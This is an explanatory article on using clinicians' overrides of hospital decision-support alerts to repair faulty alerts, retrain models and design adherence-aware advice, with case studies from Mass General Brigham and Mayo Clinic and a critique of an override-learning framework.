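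Staff at Mass General Brigham spent about an hour each working day on the override comments, plus half an hour on deeper checks. At the average volume, that hour allows roughly eight seconds per comment. A smaller hospital might struggle to spare that much staff time.

An override comment led one team to fix an alert used before heart bypass surgery. The alert warned anaesthetists when a patient had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, in the previous 24 hours. One user overrode it and wrote that the patient "already received beta blocker". The team checked the chart and found two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's list. After they added it, the alert fired 97% less often. One user's comment on a different rule was "On carvedilol!!!!!!!", and Aaron and colleagues had found that carvedilol was missing from that rule too.

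An override rate alone would not have led the team to carvedilol. Monitoring for sudden changes would not have either, because an alert that has been wrong since its first day can fire at a steady rate. But comments won't reveal faults that stop an alert from firing, because users can comment only on alerts they see.

Rubins and colleagues also sorted a random sample of 200 comments. In 19% the alert had fired inappropriately, in 14% it had reached the wrong person, and in 22% the user gave a clinical reason for an exception. These shares do not describe override comments in general, because half of the sample came from the feedback links, which supplied less than 1% of all comments.

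At Mayo Clinic, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, ranked about 1,500 alerts that interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023 by number of overrides. Eleven alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Override counts had been stable for months for eight of them and had risen sharply for the other three. A panel of more than 30 clinicians and technical staff reviewed the list in one session, and focus groups then investigated an alert that the panel did not recognise.

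That alert told nurses and doctors when a patient's isolation precautions did not match an infection. Its overrides jumped in April 2023, mostly at one site, just after the hospital system stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Nobody had changed the software, and its logic contained no error. Infection-control staff had originally wanted a list for their own use, and the bedside nurses who now received the alert felt that acting on it wasn't their job. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending it silently to infection-control staff only. They give no figures for what happened afterwards, so the carvedilol repair is better evidence that reading overrides can help fix an alert.

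Ranking alerts by overrides also has a weakness, because it favours alerts that fire often. About half of the interruptions at Mayo came from alerts tied to regulation or compliance, and a hospital may have to keep some of those no matter how often staff dismiss them.

Language models could reduce the work of reading override comments. Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Why do users override alerts?*, had GPT-4, by now an old model, and two physicians summarise 3,919 comments on eight alerts. Five experts rated the summaries without knowing who had written them, and scored GPT-4's higher for completeness (3.4 against 2.7 out of 5) and about the same otherwise. The abstract also reports a significant advantage in usefulness, but the *p*-value of 0.011 is above the paper's own threshold of 0.01. Jeong, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging ChatGPT for thematic analysis of medical best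 practice advisory data*, found substantial agreement between ChatGPT and a human coder on comments about an AI alert for deteriorating patients (kappa of 0.76 and 0.78 for two types of comment).

Even a good summary of override reasons shows only what users believe. Liu and colleagues credit the classifier with finding that 26% of rules were malfunctioning, but a person found this by opening the charts and checking whether the complaints were true.

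### Overrides as training data

A more ambitious idea is to train the model on overrides directly. Developers of language models already do something similar when they ask people which of two answers is better and train the model towards the preferred one. In *Learning from Disagreement*, Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026) propose treating an override the same way, as a clinician's statement that her own choice was better than the recommendation. They work for Altitude, a company that uses clinical AI. The paper does not test the predictions of their framework, but they say validation is "underway".

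They do not propose learning from every override alike. They divide overrides into five types, each of which should change something different.

| Type | Why the clinician departs from the advice | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Context | She knows something about the patient that the system does not, such as that he has stopped taking his pills | The information the model receives |
| Judgement | She has the same information and disagrees | The model's ranking of treatments |
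| Workflow | She agrees but has no time or staff to act now | Nothing in the model, so leave the case out of training |
| Protocol | A clinic rule takes precedence | The model's record of local rules |
| Capability | She lacks the skill or confidence to carry out the advice | The estimate of her skill, and the support she gets |

Clinicians do not label their overrides this way, so software would have to infer the type from the alternative they chose, their past overrides, their colleagues' decisions and any stated reason. The scheme also omits lost trust and habit. If a doctor dismisses a good alert because the last three were false, that override fits none of the five types, and neither do the overrides by doctors in Singapore who closed alerts in under a second.

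Overrides caused by broken rules are also poor training data. A system retrained on overrides of the beta-blocker alert might treat them as evidence that anaesthetists prefer to operate without the drug, when their patients had already received it.

The core of the framework is a formula for the probability that a clinician accepts a recommendation:

Pr[ accept | *s*, *c*, κ ] = σ( β(κ) × [ *R*(*s*, *r*, *c*) − *R*(*s*, *d*, *c*) ] )

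β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

Here *s* is the patient's condition, *c* is the setting (including how the clinic is paid) and κ is the clinician's skill in this area, from 0 to 1. *R* is the true value of an action, *r* is the recommended action and *d* is what the clinician would do by default. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The constants β₀ and β₁ are positive, so β increases with skill, and more skilled clinicians' choices follow the true values more closely.

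Suppose the recommended treatment is better by 1 unit, β₀ is 0.5 and β₁ is 2. A clinician with a skill of 0.9 accepts it 91% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 accepts it 71% of the time.

### When 35 of 50 clinicians reject good advice

Singh and colleagues' main example concerns SGLT2 inhibitors, a class of drugs that guidelines recommend for heart failure. In this plausible scenario with invented numbers, 35 of 50 primary-care clinicians have never started a patient on one and refer the patient to a cardiologist instead. The other 15 accept the advice.

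If a model is retrained on a 30% acceptance rate and every response is treated as an equally good opinion, it has to value the drug below a referral, so it starts recommending the referral. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. The override rate then drops because the clinicians were already making referrals, and the change looks like an improvement. The mistake is also hard to reverse, because clinicians no longer see the old advice and so can't provide evidence for it by accepting it.

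Their remedy is to give the skilled clinicians more weight, but whether it works depends on how much more. Suppose the 35 clinicians who reject the advice have a skill of 0.2, the 15 who accept it have a skill of 0.9, and each response has a weight of β₀ + β₁ × skill, with β₁ = 1. If β₀ = 0.1, the rejections total 35 × 0.3 = 10.5 and the acceptances 15 × 1.0 = 15, so the system keeps the advice. If β₀ = 0.5, the totals are 24.5 and 21, and the system drops it. On this simple count, the advice survives only if a skilled clinician's response weighs more than 35/15, or about 2.3 times, as much as an unskilled one's, although Singh and colleagues describe the framework as robust to suppression bias by construction.

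The acceptance formula doesn't really fit the example, either. If the drug is better than a referral, the number inside σ is positive, and every clinician should accept the advice more than half the time. Lack of skill can lower a clinician's acceptance rate towards half, but not below it. To produce 35 refusals, the formula would need another term, such as the risk a clinician sees in starting an unfamiliar drug.

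Measuring skill is even harder. The framework estimates it partly from how well the model predicts a clinician's decisions, so a model that initially matched the majority could rate the 35 as skilled and the 15 as unskilled. Singh and colleagues recognise this circularity and would check the result against patient outcomes. That check has the usual selective-labels problem, and they accept that it needs careful causal analysis.

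Conversely, if 35 clinicians reject advice because it is bad, a company that blames their lack of skill will keep giving that advice. Experienced clinicians can also share a mistaken habit, and giving their overrides extra weight would reinforce it. A safer first step would be to ask a sample of the 35 why they refused and have independent reviewers look at their cases.

### Outcomes that the old model has changed

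Retraining on patients' outcomes instead of clinicians' choices has the same problem, because a useful tool changes the outcomes. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a score that correctly identifies a drug as raising the risk of emergency admission. Doctors take patients off the drug, and admissions fall. A new model fitted to the patients' original prescriptions and later outcomes then rates the drug as fairly safe.

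Repeated retraining can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a group of patients has a 30% risk if nobody acts, and doctors' efforts lower it by half the score they see. The first model gives 30%, and doctors bring the risk down to 15%. Retrained on those outcomes, the model gives 15%, so doctors do less and the risk rises to 22.5%. The scores eventually settle at 20%, which is accurate only as long as doctors keep acting on it. If doctors react more strongly, the scores may keep swinging between a high value and a low one.

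Overrides make these data even harder to interpret. When doctors ignore a score, the outcome is closer to what would have happened without the tool, but doctors choose which scores to ignore, so those patients are not a representative sample. Among other remedies, Liley and colleagues discuss a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom the hospital does not use the score. A hospital already needs a randomised group in shadow mode to measure reliance, and that group could also serve as the hold-out set.

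### Advice designed for people who may not follow it

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take the override rate as given and ask what the tool should recommend in view of it. In their model, what actually happens is a mixture:

π(actual) = θ π(advice) + (1 − θ) π(usual)

Each π is a policy, a rule that gives the action for every situation, and θ is the share of the time the person follows the advice. The tool should give the advice that leads to the best actual policy. That advice may differ from the policy that would be best if people always followed it.

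One of their examples could represent a new treatment that a doctor isn't used to managing. If she always follows the advice, the total value is 0.55, compared with 0.50 for her usual practice. But if she starts the treatment and then returns to her usual practice at the next step, the patient does badly. When she follows each recommendation 30% of the time, the value falls to about 0.31. The new treatment is better than her usual practice only if she follows the advice more than 95% of the time, so for most doctors the tool should recommend what they already do.

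This would withdraw sound advice, just as naive retraining would, but the tool keeps its estimate that the treatment is better, so it can bring the advice back once training has raised adherence. Withdrawal is right only where following half of the advice does harm. If the 35 clinicians refer their patients as before, the advice does those patients no harm and still helps the patients of the other 15, so the tool should keep giving it.

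Some practical support comes from Alibaba's warehouses. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe how Sun and colleagues changed the box recommendations there for orders where workers had a more than 50% chance of overruling them. Departures from the advice fell by 19.3% and packing time by 4.5%. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents algorithms that learn how likely a person is to follow advice and offer it only at critical moments, which could also reduce alert fatigue. Neither approach identifies why people override, so a tool might adapt to a problem that the hospital could have fixed.

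### Matching the response to the cause

| What the overrides and checks show | Response |
|---|---|
| The alert breaks its own rule or ignores data in the record | Repair the rule or model |
| Users often cite the same fact, which the tool never receives | Add that fact to the model, or leave such cases to users |
| Experienced users with the same information disagree, and outcomes support them | Retrain the model |
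| Reviewers support most overrides of low scores but few of high ones | Raise the threshold |
| The advice is right but comes too late, or goes to someone who cannot act on it | Change the workflow |
| The advice is right, and mainly users new to the task reject it | Train and support those users |

Faulty alerts should be repaired first, because overrides of them are weak evidence about users' skill or the right threshold. Raising the threshold also means more missed cases. Suppose users override 90% of sepsis alerts with a predicted risk between 10% and 20%, but only 25% of those above 40%, and reviewers mostly agree with their decisions. Raising the threshold to 20% would then remove many unwanted alerts. If users instead override both groups of alerts equally often, a higher threshold would leave them fewer alerts to dismiss but might not make them read the rest.

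Support for users can be more specific than a training course. For the heart-failure drug, Singh and colleagues suggest adding the patient's kidney function and potassium level to the recommendation, along with a starting dose and a date for the next blood test. A hospital that can wait should introduce training and software repairs separately so that it can tell how much each has helped, which Penda cannot do.

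The same complaint can also have more than one remedy. When users told Rubins and colleagues that patients flagged by a sepsis alert were not septic, the team could have raised the alert's threshold. But they decided the problem was that the alert did not show why it had fired, so they added the risk factors, vital signs and test results that had triggered it. The alert fired as often as before, but clinicians reportedly found it better. The paper does not report whether they overrode it less or treated sepsis sooner.

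Whatever a hospital changes, it should keep a list of the advice its tool has stopped giving. Singh and colleagues recommend occasionally restoring that advice on test cases and comparing the list with current guidelines. Otherwise, a tool could have a very low override rate because it had dropped its most difficult recommendations, and nobody would have a reason to look for them.
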